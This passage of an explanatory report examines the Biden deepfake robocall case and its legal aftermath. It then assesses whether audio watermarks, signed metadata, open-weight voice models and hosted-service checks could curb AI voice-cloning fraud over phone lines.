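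Pindrop removed the noise and silence from the 39-second clip, cut it into quarter-second pieces and looked for traces that particular speech engines leave behind. Its models drew on data from 122 engines. In *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, Balasubramaniyan (2024) reported a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. When Bloomberg put Pindrop's cleaned copy through the ElevenLabs classifier, the likelihood of a match rose from 2% to 84%. Pindrop sells this kind of analysis and had an interest in publicising a success, but the magician later confirmed that he had used ElevenLabs.

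The report of the suspended account relies on one unnamed person, who told Bloomberg that ElevenLabs had traced the recording to its creator. The company declined to discuss specific incidents. If the report is right, ElevenLabs knew which customer had made the recording at least 11 days before Life named Kramer. Voice cloning on its site required a credit card, so the company probably had the customer's name too. Murphy and colleagues couldn't establish whether ElevenLabs gave that information to the New Hampshire authorities.

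### A settlement, a fine and an acquittal

The FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls that its staff had verified. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million, payable in four instalments over a year. The FCC's *Order* (2024) approving the settlement also imposes new signing terms for three years:

- Lingo may give a call an A only if Lingo itself provided the number to the calling party.
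- It must collect documents on the identity, address and line of business of any customer that buys the type of connection Life used.
- Before carrying calls for another phone company, it must confirm that the company has answered traceback requests on time for the past year.
- It may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for carrying calls.

The rule on A-level attestations is stricter than the industry standard, but it would have changed only the label on Kramer's calls, which Lingo could still have signed with a B and sent on. Life would probably have passed the identity checks, because it was an established business that Lingo had served for 16 years.

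Kramer's fine was $6 million. The FCC verified 3,000 spoofed calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The law firm Cooley (2024) points out that neither proposed fine rested on the AI voice. Kramer's was for the spoofed number and Lingo's for the false attestation, so both would have been possible if a human impressionist had read the script. (The FCC's ruling that AI voices count as "artificial" under robocall law came 18 days after the calls.)

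New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but testified that he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI, and called it "my one good deed this year", according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. He also argued that the state's voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had stripped New Hampshire of its early place in the calendar, and the state had voted early anyway. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every charge, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

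A civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters had the opposite outcome. Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting settled, and Kramer never appeared in court. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from making similar calls anywhere in the country.

By December 2025 Kramer had said he wouldn't pay the voters and had refused to pay the FCC, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). When someone ignores an FCC fine, the Justice Department has to go to court to collect it, so Kramer can go on not paying unless the department acts. It has won such a case before, getting a judgment of nearly $10 million against a man named Rhodes over thousands of spoofed calls. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to fine in June 2026, in a case about AT&T and Verizon. Talk 650 KSTE's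 *SCOTUS Sides With FCC Over Carrier Fines* (2026) explains that a company is entitled to a jury trial only if the Justice Department tries to enforce the fine.

### If the recording had carried a watermark

Suppose ElevenLabs' software had hidden a watermark in the recording, and suppose the mark could survive a phone line, which is far from certain.

Voice Broadcasting would have had the best opportunity to detect a watermark. Kramer emailed the firm the recording the day before the calls, so it had a clean digital file and time to check it, and it edited the file to add the opt-out sentence. A detector would have shown that the voice was synthetic. But anyone at the firm who played the file would already have heard the president telling people not to vote, and the client was a consultant who wanted the calls to display someone else's number. Kramer said the firm didn't know what he was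 doing. A watermark would have made that harder to believe, but it would have helped voters only if the firm had been willing to refuse the job.

Lingo couldn't have detected the watermark in the recording before signing the call, because a provider signs a call before there is any audio. To look for watermarks, a phone company would have to run its customers' calls through a detector, which raises privacy problems that checking a number doesn't.

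If a terminating provider had been scanning calls for a watermark, it might have been quick enough to warn the listener. Pindrop's score for the clip dropped into the synthetic range after two seconds and stayed there. Pindrop analyzed a recording days later and used a different technique, but a watermark detector that was as fast would have left time for a spoken warning or a notice on the screen. Judging by the word count, the false advice about saving one's vote came about 15 seconds into the message. Kramer had also ordered the recording played to answering machines, and a voicemail service could take longer to scan a stored message before the customer heard it.

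Blocking every watermarked call would also block AI-voiced pharmacy reminders, so the provider could reasonably do little more than warn the recipient. A warning would have been useful for the New Hampshire calls because the message relied on people believing that Biden was speaking. Some voters might still have assumed that his campaign had cloned his voice with permission.

Another possibility is to detect the campaign centrally and block its remaining calls. *Catching the Next Biden Deepfake Robocall* (Shahbuddin, 2024) describes how Pindrop and YouMail added deepfake detection to a network that collects robocalls after the New Hampshire case. Such a network would have had to work very fast. If Kramer's calls started on schedule at 6:15 pm, they went out at about 168 a minute, so every five minutes spent confirming the fake and alerting phone companies would have let through about 840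 more.

A watermark would have been most useful to the investigators. On 22 January they could have learned within minutes that the voice came from ElevenLabs, without waiting for Pindrop or wondering about the 2% result. If the watermark had also contained a code for the user's account, a subpoena to ElevenLabs might have led them to the magician, and then to Kramer, a week or two before Life gave them Kramer's name. That would still have been too late for most voters, because the primary was on 23 January.

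The extra evidence probably would not have changed what happened to Kramer. He publicly took responsibility three days after the magician came forward, and the jury that acquitted him had heard him admit to arranging the calls.

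## Watermarks and signed metadata in speech sent over a phone line

Kramer's recording reached New Hampshire voters only as sound. If the file he emailed to Voice Broadcasting had carried a signed label identifying the voice as software-generated, the label would have stayed on the firm's computer. A phone call has no place for an attached file, which rules out signed metadata for almost every call. A watermark can travel with the voice because it is part of the sound, but any change the phone line makes to the voice also affects the watermark.

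### Where signed metadata gets lost

The main standard for signed metadata comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A voice service that follows it attaches a manifest to each audio file, which is a signed record of the file's origin and edits. The manifest also holds a cryptographic hash that ties it to the audio data. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that this tie holds only while the bytes stay the same. Re-encoding a file or uploading it to a website can strip the manifest or make it invalid.

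When someone plays an audio file into a phone call, the calling software turns the file into a stream of sound, compresses that stream again and sends it in short packets. The file's signed manifest isn't sent with the packets, and it wouldn't match the new data even if someone sent it separately. If a scammer converts his own voice live, there may never be a file to attach a manifest to.

The PASSporT that attests to the calling number avoids this problem because it travels in the message that sets up the call. But the phone company signs it before anyone has spoken, so it can't also attest to the voice.

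C2PA's standard has a fallback called a soft binding, which lets a checker use the content itself to look up a lost manifest. A soft binding can be either a watermark or a content fingerprint. A fingerprint is a code computed from how the audio sounds, which the checker compares with a registry of known recordings. This could catch a message that a scammer plays to thousands of people, if someone had registered it. It can't identify speech that software generates during the call, since nobody could have registered it beforehand.

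### How a neural watermark works

Researchers at Meta released AudioSeal in 2024 to help detect cloned voices, and other researchers still use it as a benchmark. It consists of two neural networks. The first, the generator, takes in speech and produces a second sound of the same length, faint enough for the speech to hide it. The software then adds this sound to the speech, as Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, describe:

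marked speech = original speech + α × watermark signal

The number α sets the strength of the watermark. The generator adapts the signal to the speech instead of adding a fixed tone or hiss. AudioSeal uses auditory masking, the tendency of a loud sound to cover quieter ones close to it in time and pitch.

The second network is the detector, which the developers train together with the generator. In each round, the generator marks some speech and other software damages the result, for example by adding noise, filtering out some frequencies or compressing it as an MP3. The detector then tries to tell marked speech from unmarked speech. The training software adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's errors and the audible difference between the marked and original speech. The generator learns to put the watermark where the damage used in training doesn't destroy it, but the watermark may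 still not survive kinds of damage that the developers left out.

The detector gives each audio sample in a recording (there are 16,000 per second) a probability of containing the watermark. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) follows the official software and scores the whole recording by the share of samples with a probability above 0.5.

Whoever runs the detector then has to choose a threshold. Kazempourradi and colleagues used 0.8, so at least 38,400 of the 48,000 samples in a three-second clip would have to look marked. None of their unmarked clips scored above 0.24. A threshold between 0.24 and 0.8 would have caused no false alarms in that test and might have caught more damaged watermarks.

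AudioSeal can also hide a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 possible messages. That is enough to identify a voice service and its software version, but not enough to give each customer of a large service a separate code. Reading the message is harder than detecting the watermark, because one wrong bit changes the message.

### What a phone line does to the sound

Traditional phone calls carry only a narrow band of frequencies. G.711, a codec (compression method) common on landlines and internet calls, takes 8,000 samples a second, so it can't represent frequencies above 4,000 Hz. AMR-NB, an older mobile codec, keeps 200 to 3,400 Hz, according to *Catch You and I Can* (2023), a study of tracing the real speaker behind a converted voice. AudioSeal works on sound with frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, so a narrowband call removes at least the upper half of its range.

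AudioSeal watermarks remain detectable when high frequencies are removed. When Juvela removed everything above 4,000 Hz from marked speech, the detector still found every watermark. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) removed nearly everything above 750 Hz. The detector still found 99.5% of the watermarks, but it recovered the complete hidden message in only 3% of clips.

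Compression can damage a watermark in a phone call, as can narrow bandwidth. Apart from its narrow bandwidth, G.711 changes the sound little, because it mainly rounds each sample to a coarser value. Mobile codecs compress speech much more. They use a model of how the human voice produces speech and send mostly the model's settings, so a watermark added as a faint sound may not survive.

Internet calls also lose packets, and the receiving phone fills each gap with audio estimated from the sound around it. A few gaps shouldn't much affect a detection score that pools thousands of samples. When Brulec and colleagues dropped a fifth of the audio, AudioSeal's detector still found every watermark. But real calls lose packets in bursts, which may make the watermark harder to detect.

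A caller may also play the cloned voice through a loudspeaker next to a phone, which adds room echo and microphone noise. AudioSeal's detection rate fell to 81.7% when Juvela simulated the echo of real rooms.

Noise suppression, which many phones and calling apps apply automatically, could harm a watermark more than reduced bandwidth does, because the software may remove a faint watermark as noise. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) added noise to marked speech and then cleaned it with two neural noise removers. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses watermarks or raises false alarms. AudioSeal scored 0.995 on speech with reduced bandwidth but no more than 0.08 after noise removal. Noise suppression in an ordinary phone may be gentler than these research tools.

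### Few tests use real telephone codecs

Researchers often simulate a phone line with filters and added noise instead of running speech through telephone codecs. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Its system marks the speech of a live human caller instead of an AI voice, but the watermark has to pass through the same phone channel.

| Codec | Marks found in marked speech | False alarms in unmarked speech |
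|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 19% |
| G.711 | 98% | 19% |
| Opus, 96 kilobits per second | 97% | 20% |
| Opus, 48 kilobits per second | 8% | 50% |
| Speex, 16 kilobits per second | 6% | 1% |

Opus and Speex are codecs for internet calls. With Opus at 48 kilobits per second, the detector reported a watermark more often in unmarked speech than in marked speech. For comparison, AMR-NB uses at most 12.2 kilobits per second.

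Even the G.711 result may be too favourable, because the codec alone doesn't reproduce the filters on a real line. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues removed the sound below 300 Hz and above 8,000 Hz, and detection fell from 93% to 29%. But these figures are for one watermark, and others are more robust. Juvela detected AudioSeal's watermark in every clip after compression with Opus at only 32 kilobits per second.

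There seem to be no published tests of current neural watermarks on AMR or its successor EVS, although most mobile calls use one of these codecs. *Catch You and I Can* offers indirect evidence. Its method for tracing a speaker had an error rate of about 3.3% without a codec, 4% after G.711 and 6.9% after AMR-NB. This suggests that AMR-NB destroys more fine detail than G.711, but a watermark is a different kind of signal and could survive better or worse.

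A live call also leaves little time to add a watermark. Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CallShield*, note that AudioSeal and similar systems work on clips of a second or more, while people notice delays above about 200 milliseconds. This matters much more for voice conversion, where the output has to keep up with someone talking, than for text-to-speech, where the software can mark a sentence before playing it.

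CallShield, which marks speech to prove who is calling, hides one bit in each 40 milliseconds of 8,000-sample-a-second speech. That gives 25 bits a second. Rabhi and colleagues trained and tested it on recordings of real phone conversations, though they simulated the damage to the watermark with noise, echo and filters. With no damage at all, they recovered a complete 16-bit message 67% of the time, and under the harshest distortions less than 20% of the time. (They report the accuracy for single bits in undamaged speech as 98% in one place and 94% in another.)

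*New security and control protocol for VoIP based on steganography*, a 2006 proposal for watermarking internet calls, cites results in which only about one bit per second survived heavy compression. At that rate, AudioSeal's 16-bit message would take about 16 seconds to send. Neural watermarks have improved on this, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement remains on an ordinary mobile call.

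### Survival through neural codecs

A neural codec is a learned compressor that turns speech into a compact code and then rebuilds the speech from it. The rebuilt speech may sound nearly identical to the original while differing in almost every sample. Brulec and colleagues explain that watermarks are hard to preserve through this process because a watermark should be inaudible, and a neural codec discards whatever a listener wouldn't miss.

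The tests below use neural codecs, which ordinary phone networks don't normally use, so they don't reproduce the conditions of a phone line. They are still relevant because speech generators and audio tools increasingly use such codecs, and a cloned voice may pass through one before the call begins.

Juvela compared AudioSeal with new watermarking models that he trained against particular neural codecs. He tested 1,000 recordings, with the threshold set so that about 1% of unmarked recordings would cause a false alarm. The table shows the share of watermarks found by AudioSeal and by the most robust of the new models, which he trained against two low-bitrate codecs.

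| What happened to the marked speech | AudioSeal | Juvela's model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 96.8% |
| Opus at 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 92.4% |
| Removal of sound above 4,000 Hz | 100% | 69.4% |
| Room echo | 81.7% | 25.4% |
| One of three low-bitrate neural codecs | about 1% | 77% to 84% |
| Two neural codecs in a row | 7.2% | 50.9% |

After any of the three low-bitrate codecs, AudioSeal's detector reported watermarks in marked speech about as often as it would have in unmarked speech. The new model did far better, though it was trained on two of those codecs. On the third, it found 77.2% of the watermarks.

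But the new model was clearly less robust than AudioSeal to the two kinds of damage most typical of a phone call, narrow bandwidth and room echo. A voice service that chose its watermark by the neural codec results alone could end up with one that works worse on phone calls.

Chernin and Fetaya tested six watermarks on 2,620 recordings, allowing 1% false alarms on undamaged speech. Their own system, CRAW, had F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.99 on three neural codecs, only one of which was used in its training. None of the five older systems scored above 0.25 on those codecs. CRAW also scored 0.995 after the speech was converted to 8,000 samples a second, but they didn't test it on echo or telephone codecs.

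Brulec and colleagues tested how well watermarks in speech survive repeated passes through the same neural codec. AudioSeal's detector found its watermark in all 2,000 three-second clips after one pass, 88.4% after two, 39.3% after three and 11.2% after four. Their own watermark was detectable in 89.3% of clips after four passes.

This decline is steeper than the formula for lost call signatures predicts. If every pass after the first independently preserved 88.4% of the watermarks, 69% would remain after the fourth. The actual figure is far lower because each pass weakens the watermark until its detection score falls below the threshold. Unlike a call signature, which arrives intact or not at all, a watermark can survive one conversion in a weakened state and fail at the next.

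A watermark remains detectable after its hidden message can no longer be read. After one pass at the lower bit rate of 6 kilobits per second, AudioSeal's detector still found 60.5% of the watermarks but read the complete message in only 0.1% of clips. A phone company might then learn that a voice was synthetic without learning what an investigator would most want to know, which service had made it.

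Results also vary greatly between codecs. In *NeuMark*, Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) found that one codec reduced nearly all of the seven watermarks they tested to chance, including two of their own design. *VocBulwark* (2026) describes a watermark built into the speech generator, which kept about 98% to 99% of its message bits through several neural codecs. A service that controls its own generator can use this approach, but this kind of watermark can't be added to a finished recording.

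All these tests use processing that isn't meant to remove the watermark. A scammer trying to remove one can choose the processing and check whether it worked, so survival rates would be lower. The scammer may not need to remove one at all, since some models that anyone can download don't add a watermark.

### What robustness costs in sound quality

A stronger watermark survives more damage but is easier to hear. Researchers usually estimate the effect on sound quality with PESQ, software that predicts how listeners would rate speech on a scale that ends at about 4.5. Chernin and Fetaya consider speech with a score above 4 nearly indistinguishable from the original.

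When they first trained their watermark against neural codecs and other damage, its PESQ score fell from 4.02 to 3.06. They then made three changes:

1. They let the detector concentrate on the most useful moments of a recording instead of averaging all of it, which raised the score to 3.58.
2. They removed the watermark from the 10% of the sound where it did most harm to quality. This raised the score to 4.09, but the F1 score on the hardest codec fell from 0.95 to 0.68.
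3. They repeated each bit of the message three times, which brought the hardest codec back to 0.84 and left PESQ at 4.00.

The second step takes about 150 milliseconds per clip on a graphics processor. That is acceptable for a recording, but it would use up most of the delay a live conversation can tolerate.

Hu and colleagues raised the share of message bits that survived a neural codec from 78.8% to 97.1%, while PESQ, a measure of speech quality, fell from 3.73 to 3.43. Brulec and colleagues' watermark scored 3.32, against 4.48 for AudioSeal. Speech passed through the codec they use to insert the watermark scored only 3.89 even without a watermark, so much of the loss came from the codec.

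A lower score may not bother listeners. In Juvela's listening test, 26 people compared marked speech with the originals and showed no clear preference, even when his most robust model had marked the speech. Phone calls may also allow a stronger watermark than music or podcasts, since people expect calls to sound worse. That guess needs testing, and a service would have to know that its audio was going to a phone before it could adjust the strength.

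### What a detected mark would tell the recipient

Suppose the watermark survives every call and the detector never makes a mistake. How much would a recipient learn about whether the call is a scam? The answer depends on how many honest callers use AI voices and how many scammers use marked ones. Nobody has good figures for either, so the following numbers are assumptions:

- 5% of all calls use a lawful AI voice, and all of these carry a mark.
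- 0.1% of all calls are scams with an AI voice, and 30% of these carry a mark.
- No other call carries a mark.

Out of 100,000 calls, that gives:

| Type of call | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful AI voice | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| AI-voice scam | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All other calls | 0 | 94,900 | 94,900 |
| Total | 5,030 | 94,970 | 100,000 |

The chance that a marked call is an AI-voice scam is 30 ÷ 5,030, or about 0.6%. For an unmarked call, it is 70 ÷ 94,970, or about 0.07%. Before the recipient checks for a mark, the chance is 0.1%.

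A mark therefore raises the probability that a call is a scam sixfold, but more than 99% of marked calls are still lawful. A phone company that blocked all marked calls would stop 167 lawful ones for every scam. The absence of a mark lowers the probability of an AI-voice scam by only about a quarter, and it does not help detect scammers who use their own voices, whose calls are included in the table's "other calls".

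Better marking would help less than one might expect. If every AI-voice scam carried a mark, only about 2% of marked calls would be scams (100 ÷ 5,100), because lawful AI calls would outnumber scams by 50 to 1. The benefit would be that no unmarked call could be an AI-voice scam. If no scammer used software that marks its output, every marked call would be honest, and a label warning people about AI voices would steer them away from honest calls.

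A mark is much stronger evidence of a scam if the caller claims to be a particular person. Suppose 100,000 calls seem to come in the voice of a relative. Ten are scams with a cloned voice, and three of those carry a mark. The only other marked call is honest, from someone who has lost the ability to speak and uses a clone of their old voice. Three of the four marked calls would then be scams. The phone company can't easily single out these calls because, unlike the recipient, it doesn't know whose voice the recipient thinks they are hearing. This is another reason to warn recipients instead of blocking the call.

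### The cost of false alarms

At a false alarm rate of 1%, which several of these studies aim for, a real detector would flag about 950 of the 94,970 unmarked calls in the first example. Nearly all of those callers would be people speaking in their own voices, and they would outnumber the marked scams by about 30 to 1. When a patient hangs up on a doctor mistaken for a robot, the error hurts both of them.

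In the example of the relative's voice, the same rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the three marked scams, so a warning would be right about 0.3% of the time instead of 75%. After a few false warnings about their real grandchildren, people would probably stop paying attention. To keep warnings right more than half the time, the detector could raise only about one false alarm in 100,000 calls.

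Confirming such a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that a tester would need 3,688 independent recordings with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Their own test had 46. By the same formula, showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 370,000 recordings. Different versions of one recording don't count as independent, because they tend to pass or fail together.

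Damage to the sound can also raise the false alarm rate. Brulec and colleagues set their detector to allow about 1% false alarms, but it flagged 15.1% of unmarked clips when there was white noise in the background. In the same study, AudioSeal's detector raised no false alarms on undamaged speech, but it flagged 7.6% of unmarked clips after one pass through a neural codec at a very low bit rate. A detector that works well on clean recordings could therefore be most likely to wrongly flag people calling from noisy streets or over poor connections.

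Longer calls are also more likely to set off a false alarm. The 1% false-alarm rate in Brulec and colleagues' study is for a three-second clip, and a five-minute call contains 100 of those. If each clip had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of five-minute calls would set off at least one. The clips in a call aren't independent, and a well-designed detector would pool evidence over a longer stretch. But pooling delays the warning, and a scammer may need only a minute.

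### Who would run the detector

A detector on the recipient's side has to check the audio for the watermark. The terminating provider could run the detector for all its customers if they accepted the loss of privacy, but it couldn't check calls that an app encrypts end to end. The recipient's phone is a better place for the detector because the audio doesn't have to leave the phone.

Phones seem to have enough computing power to run a detector. Hao and colleagues ran theirs on nine phones, and it took 1 to 22 milliseconds to check each 200 milliseconds of sound. The phone's maker or the calling app's developer would still have to build the detector in, because another company's app may not have access to the audio of an ordinary phone call.

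The detector also has to match the watermark. A detector trained for AudioSeal won't find another company's watermark, and C2PA's list of soft bindings included 44 watermarks for various media in September 2026. A phone that checked for ten of them, each with an independent false alarm rate of 1%, would flag nearly 10% of unmarked calls. Phone companies share one standard for signing calls, but there is no equivalent for speech watermarks. Voice services would have to agree on one, or phone makers would have to accept that their phones would miss some watermarks.

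### Marks on genuine speech

Most of the studies above tested watermarks by adding them to recordings of real people. That is a normal way to test them, but it also shows that a watermark is evidence only that someone ran the marking software on the sound, not that the voice is synthetic.

An editing program could mark genuine speech as AI-generated by accident if it marks everything it exports, including an interview that it merely cleaned up. Someone could also add the mark on purpose, for instance to make a genuine recording of a threat or a bribe look fake. There is less to gain on a live call, because a scammer has no reason to make his own voice look artificial. The danger is greater for recordings and voicemails that people later want to use as evidence.

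A voice service can make its watermark harder to forge by keeping the watermark generator private, as long as nobody copies or imitates it. AudioSeal is public, so anyone can use it to mark any recording.

A digital signature inside the watermark would give stronger protection, but a phone call has little room for one. The signature in a PASSporT is 512 bits long, so at CallShield's 25 bits a second it would take more than 20 seconds of speech, even if every bit arrived intact. The signature would also have to be tied to some feature of the speech that survives the phone line, or a forger could copy a valid signature from one recording to another. Without a signature, a recipient who finds a watermark has to trust that only the voice service could have put it there, because nothing in the audio proves this.

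## Voice models that anyone can download and run

Anyone calling a US phone has to go through a phone company. Even a careless or dishonest company has a name, an entry in an FCC database and, if it signs calls, a certificate. The FCC can fine the company, or order every other phone company to refuse its calls, as it did with 1,203 companies in August 2025.

A scammer can clone a voice without using anyone's service by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published as a file, and running it on his own computer. He needs no credential, the developer never learns what he types, and nobody can withdraw the copy he has downloaded.

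A scammer who runs a voice model on his own computer still needs a phone company to carry the call, so attestation and traceback work as well, or as badly, as they do for any other call. The parallel with STIR/SHAKEN fails for the audio, because only the scammer is in a position to mark the speech, whereas on a hosted service the company running the software can do it.

### Four releases and what happened to them

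In November 2026, tts-bench, an independent benchmark of speech software, covered 99 open-source models. Some can't clone a voice, such as Soprano, a very small English model mentioned in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026). The four models described below can clone a voice.

| Model | Released | Mark on the output | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice (Microsoft) | August 2025 | Spoken disclaimer and watermark | MIT |
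| Qwen3-TTS (Alibaba) | January 2026 | None mentioned | Apache 2.0 |
| Chatterbox Multilingual v3 (Resemble AI) | June 2026 | Watermark | MIT |
| Drama 3 (Fish Audio) | October 2026 | None mentioned | Fish Audio's own |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard open-source licences. They let anyone use, alter and pass on the software, and neither has a rule about cloning other people's voices.

Microsoft announced the most precautions of the four. According to Jinstudio's *VibeVoice*, a re-upload of Microsoft's model card (the description published with a model), every generated audio file would contain an audible statement such as "This segment was generated by AI" and an inaudible watermark. Microsoft also said it logged requests, and it ruled out using the model for impersonation without recorded consent or for live deepfakes on phone calls.

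On 5 September 2025, eleven days after the release, Microsoft removed the code because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), which does not describe the misuse. The larger version of the model also disappeared from Microsoft's pages. By then it was too late to withdraw either. *vibevoice-models*, a mirror of the release, notes that a user had saved the larger model the day before and that volunteers maintain a copy of the code. The MIT licence allows such copies. In August 2026, users' copies of the larger model were still online with Microsoft Research's request to "use responsibly", and Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* still listed the smaller model.

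Model weights can't send Microsoft logs of what someone does with them offline, so the mirror's maintainers are wrong to include logging among the safeguards "baked into the released weights". The spoken disclaimer and the watermark probably depend on the surrounding code too, and whoever runs the model controls that code. The disclaimer would have been the more useful safeguard on a phone call, since the listener needs no detector to understand it, but no scammer would choose to leave it in.

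Resemble AI's software marks its output by default, adding a watermark called PerTh as the last step of generation in all 25 supported languages (Jin, 2026, *Chatterbox Multilingual v3*). The detector is public, so a phone maker could adopt it without paying Resemble. Jin says the company designed PerTh to survive telephone codecs, but gives no figures for phone calls and acknowledges that Resemble hasn't published systematic tests against deliberate removal.

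Because the watermark is added in a separate final step, it is also easy to leave out. Resemble itself leaves it out of the version of Chatterbox that businesses run through an optimised package from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and they have to ask Resemble for a key if they want it. For everyone else, the watermark is on by default, so it marks the speech of people who don't mind it or haven't noticed it. They may well be the majority of users, but few of them are likely to be scammers.

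The watermark also helps investigators less than a hosted service's watermark could. PerTh shows that Chatterbox made the audio, but not which version or which user, and people have downloaded Chatterbox more than 10 million times, according to Resemble AI's *Resemble Text-to-Speech*. In the New Hampshire case, by contrast, a watermark from ElevenLabs would have led investigators to a company with customer records.

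In August 2026 Resemble stopped selling voice software and turned to deepfake detection, leaving Chatterbox online as an unsupported archive. Chatterbox still works as it did before, whereas customers of a phone company that closes can no longer place calls through it.

The other two developers don't mention a watermark in their models' documentation, and they would presumably advertise one if they had added it. Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, offers voice cloning from a three-second sample with a delay as low as 97 milliseconds, which is short enough for conversation. The smallest version was downloaded 534,049 times in one month. Bartlett gives its size as 2.5 gigabytes, and a volunteer's compressed version runs without a graphics card.

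Drama 3, which Fish Audio (2026) launched on 13 October, is much larger. According to Bartlett, it needs 37 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it doesn't fit on the 24-gigabyte card he recommends models for. Its predecessor, S2-Pro, does run on consumer hardware and clones a voice from 10 to 30 seconds of speech, according to Fish Audio's documentation. Smaller models also keep appearing. Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini*, listed in November 2026 under Apache 2.0, covers 43 languages and takes a sample of 5 to 10 seconds.

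A scammer loses little quality by avoiding hosted services. *Fish Audio S3 Pro* (Cao, 2026) describes a hosted model built for live calls that has the same architecture as the downloadable Drama 3 and ties for first place in a blind listening comparison. In a test of how accurately speech software reads phone numbers, prices, addresses and medical terms, S3 Pro scored 100% and Drama 3 scored 97.3%. The company chose which benchmarks to report, but this difference would matter little to a scammer who needs only one frightened sentence in a grandson's voice.

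### What a licence can do

Some developers try to control misuse through licence terms. The licence for Boson AI's *Higgs Audio v3 TTS 4B* prohibits cloning without consent, impersonation, fraud and election deception. Fish Audio's terms mostly concern commercial use. Drama 3 is free for commercial use only while a company's revenue stays below $500,000 a year, and selling it as a hosted service requires a separate licence. Fish Audio threatens action against licence violations but disclaims responsibility for illegal use. The disclaimer for Resemble AI's *Chatterbox TTS* consists of the sentence "Don't use this model to do bad things" and a note about where the prompts came from.

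A developer can sue over a breached licence only if it can find the person who breached it. Fraud is already a crime, so a scammer who isn't deterred by prison won't be deterred by a software licence. Licence terms can have more effect on businesses that build products on a model, because those businesses can be identified and have assets to lose. Fish Audio, for instance, requires anyone who distributes a product based on its research-licensed models to display the words "Built with Fish Audio". A developer could use a similar clause to require hosted resellers to keep a watermark switched on.

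### How much hosted services check

A hosted service runs the model on its own computers and handles every request, so it can require proof that the speaker agreed, refuse suspicious text, mark each file, keep records and close accounts. After the Biden call, ElevenLabs reportedly traced the recording to a customer and suspended the account.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of six services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

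| Service | What it required before cloning |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar statement that the user had the right to clone the voice |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time |
| Descript | A recording of the speaker reading a consent statement |

Resemble's check failed when the researchers played it an existing recording. NBC Miami calls Descript's check somewhat effective, because a consent statement is hard to fake without a clone from another service, while IT Brew reports that Consumer Reports thought it easy to bypass. Both can be right, because the check stops someone who has only Descript but not someone who first clones the voice on a laxer service. The strictest company's protection therefore depends partly on its competitors' checks.

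Four of the six services also asked customers for only a name and an email address, Claburn reported in The Register. The FCC's know-your-customer proposal would require phone companies to collect considerably more.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the FTC, reports a later audit of one of the six, Speechify. By July 2026 Speechify was asking users to read a script aloud before cloning a voice, but the students found that it didn't check whether the recording matched the script, and users could upload a file instead. Speechify also voiced all the scripts the students gave it from known scams, including ones about an unpaid postal fee, a boss who wanted gift cards and a grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. The students also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to deliver the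 New Hampshire message.

The document argues a case against the company and overstates parts of it. The students write that a scammer can open an account under a false name "without any digital trail" to a real person. But Speechify Studio offers cloning only on paid plans, which start at $19 a month and, as the students complain elsewhere, are billed annually. Most customers would leave a payment record, although the students also say that users can get around some of the paywalls. Their evidence on content is much stronger, because they submitted some of the most recognisable scam scripts in circulation and nothing stopped them.

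The advantage of hosted services is mostly potential, because a company that receives every request can choose not to review any of them. Similarly, Lingo could have checked Life's numbers but relied on a form instead.

Developers can also move from open to hosted release. Mistral, a French AI company, had published the weights of its earlier Voxtral speech models, but in October 2026 it offered Voxtral 3's speech generator only through its own servers. If other leading developers did the same, controls on hosted services would cover more of the best voices. People could still use the older models, though, and there are strong alternatives, such as those from Fish Audio and Qwen.

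### Putting the mark inside the generator

Chatterbox's watermark goes onto finished speech, as AudioSeal's does. Researchers have tried to make marking part of generation itself, so that there is no separate step to omit. Wu, Huang and Toda (2026), in *NeuMark-Native*, do this with VALL-E, a speech generator that works in two stages:

1. VALL-E predicts tokens, which are numbers standing for short stretches of sound. There are several layers of them for each moment of speech.
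2. A watermark network alters the tokens in every layer so that they carry a 16-bit message.
3. A decoder, the second half of the generator, turns the altered tokens into sound.

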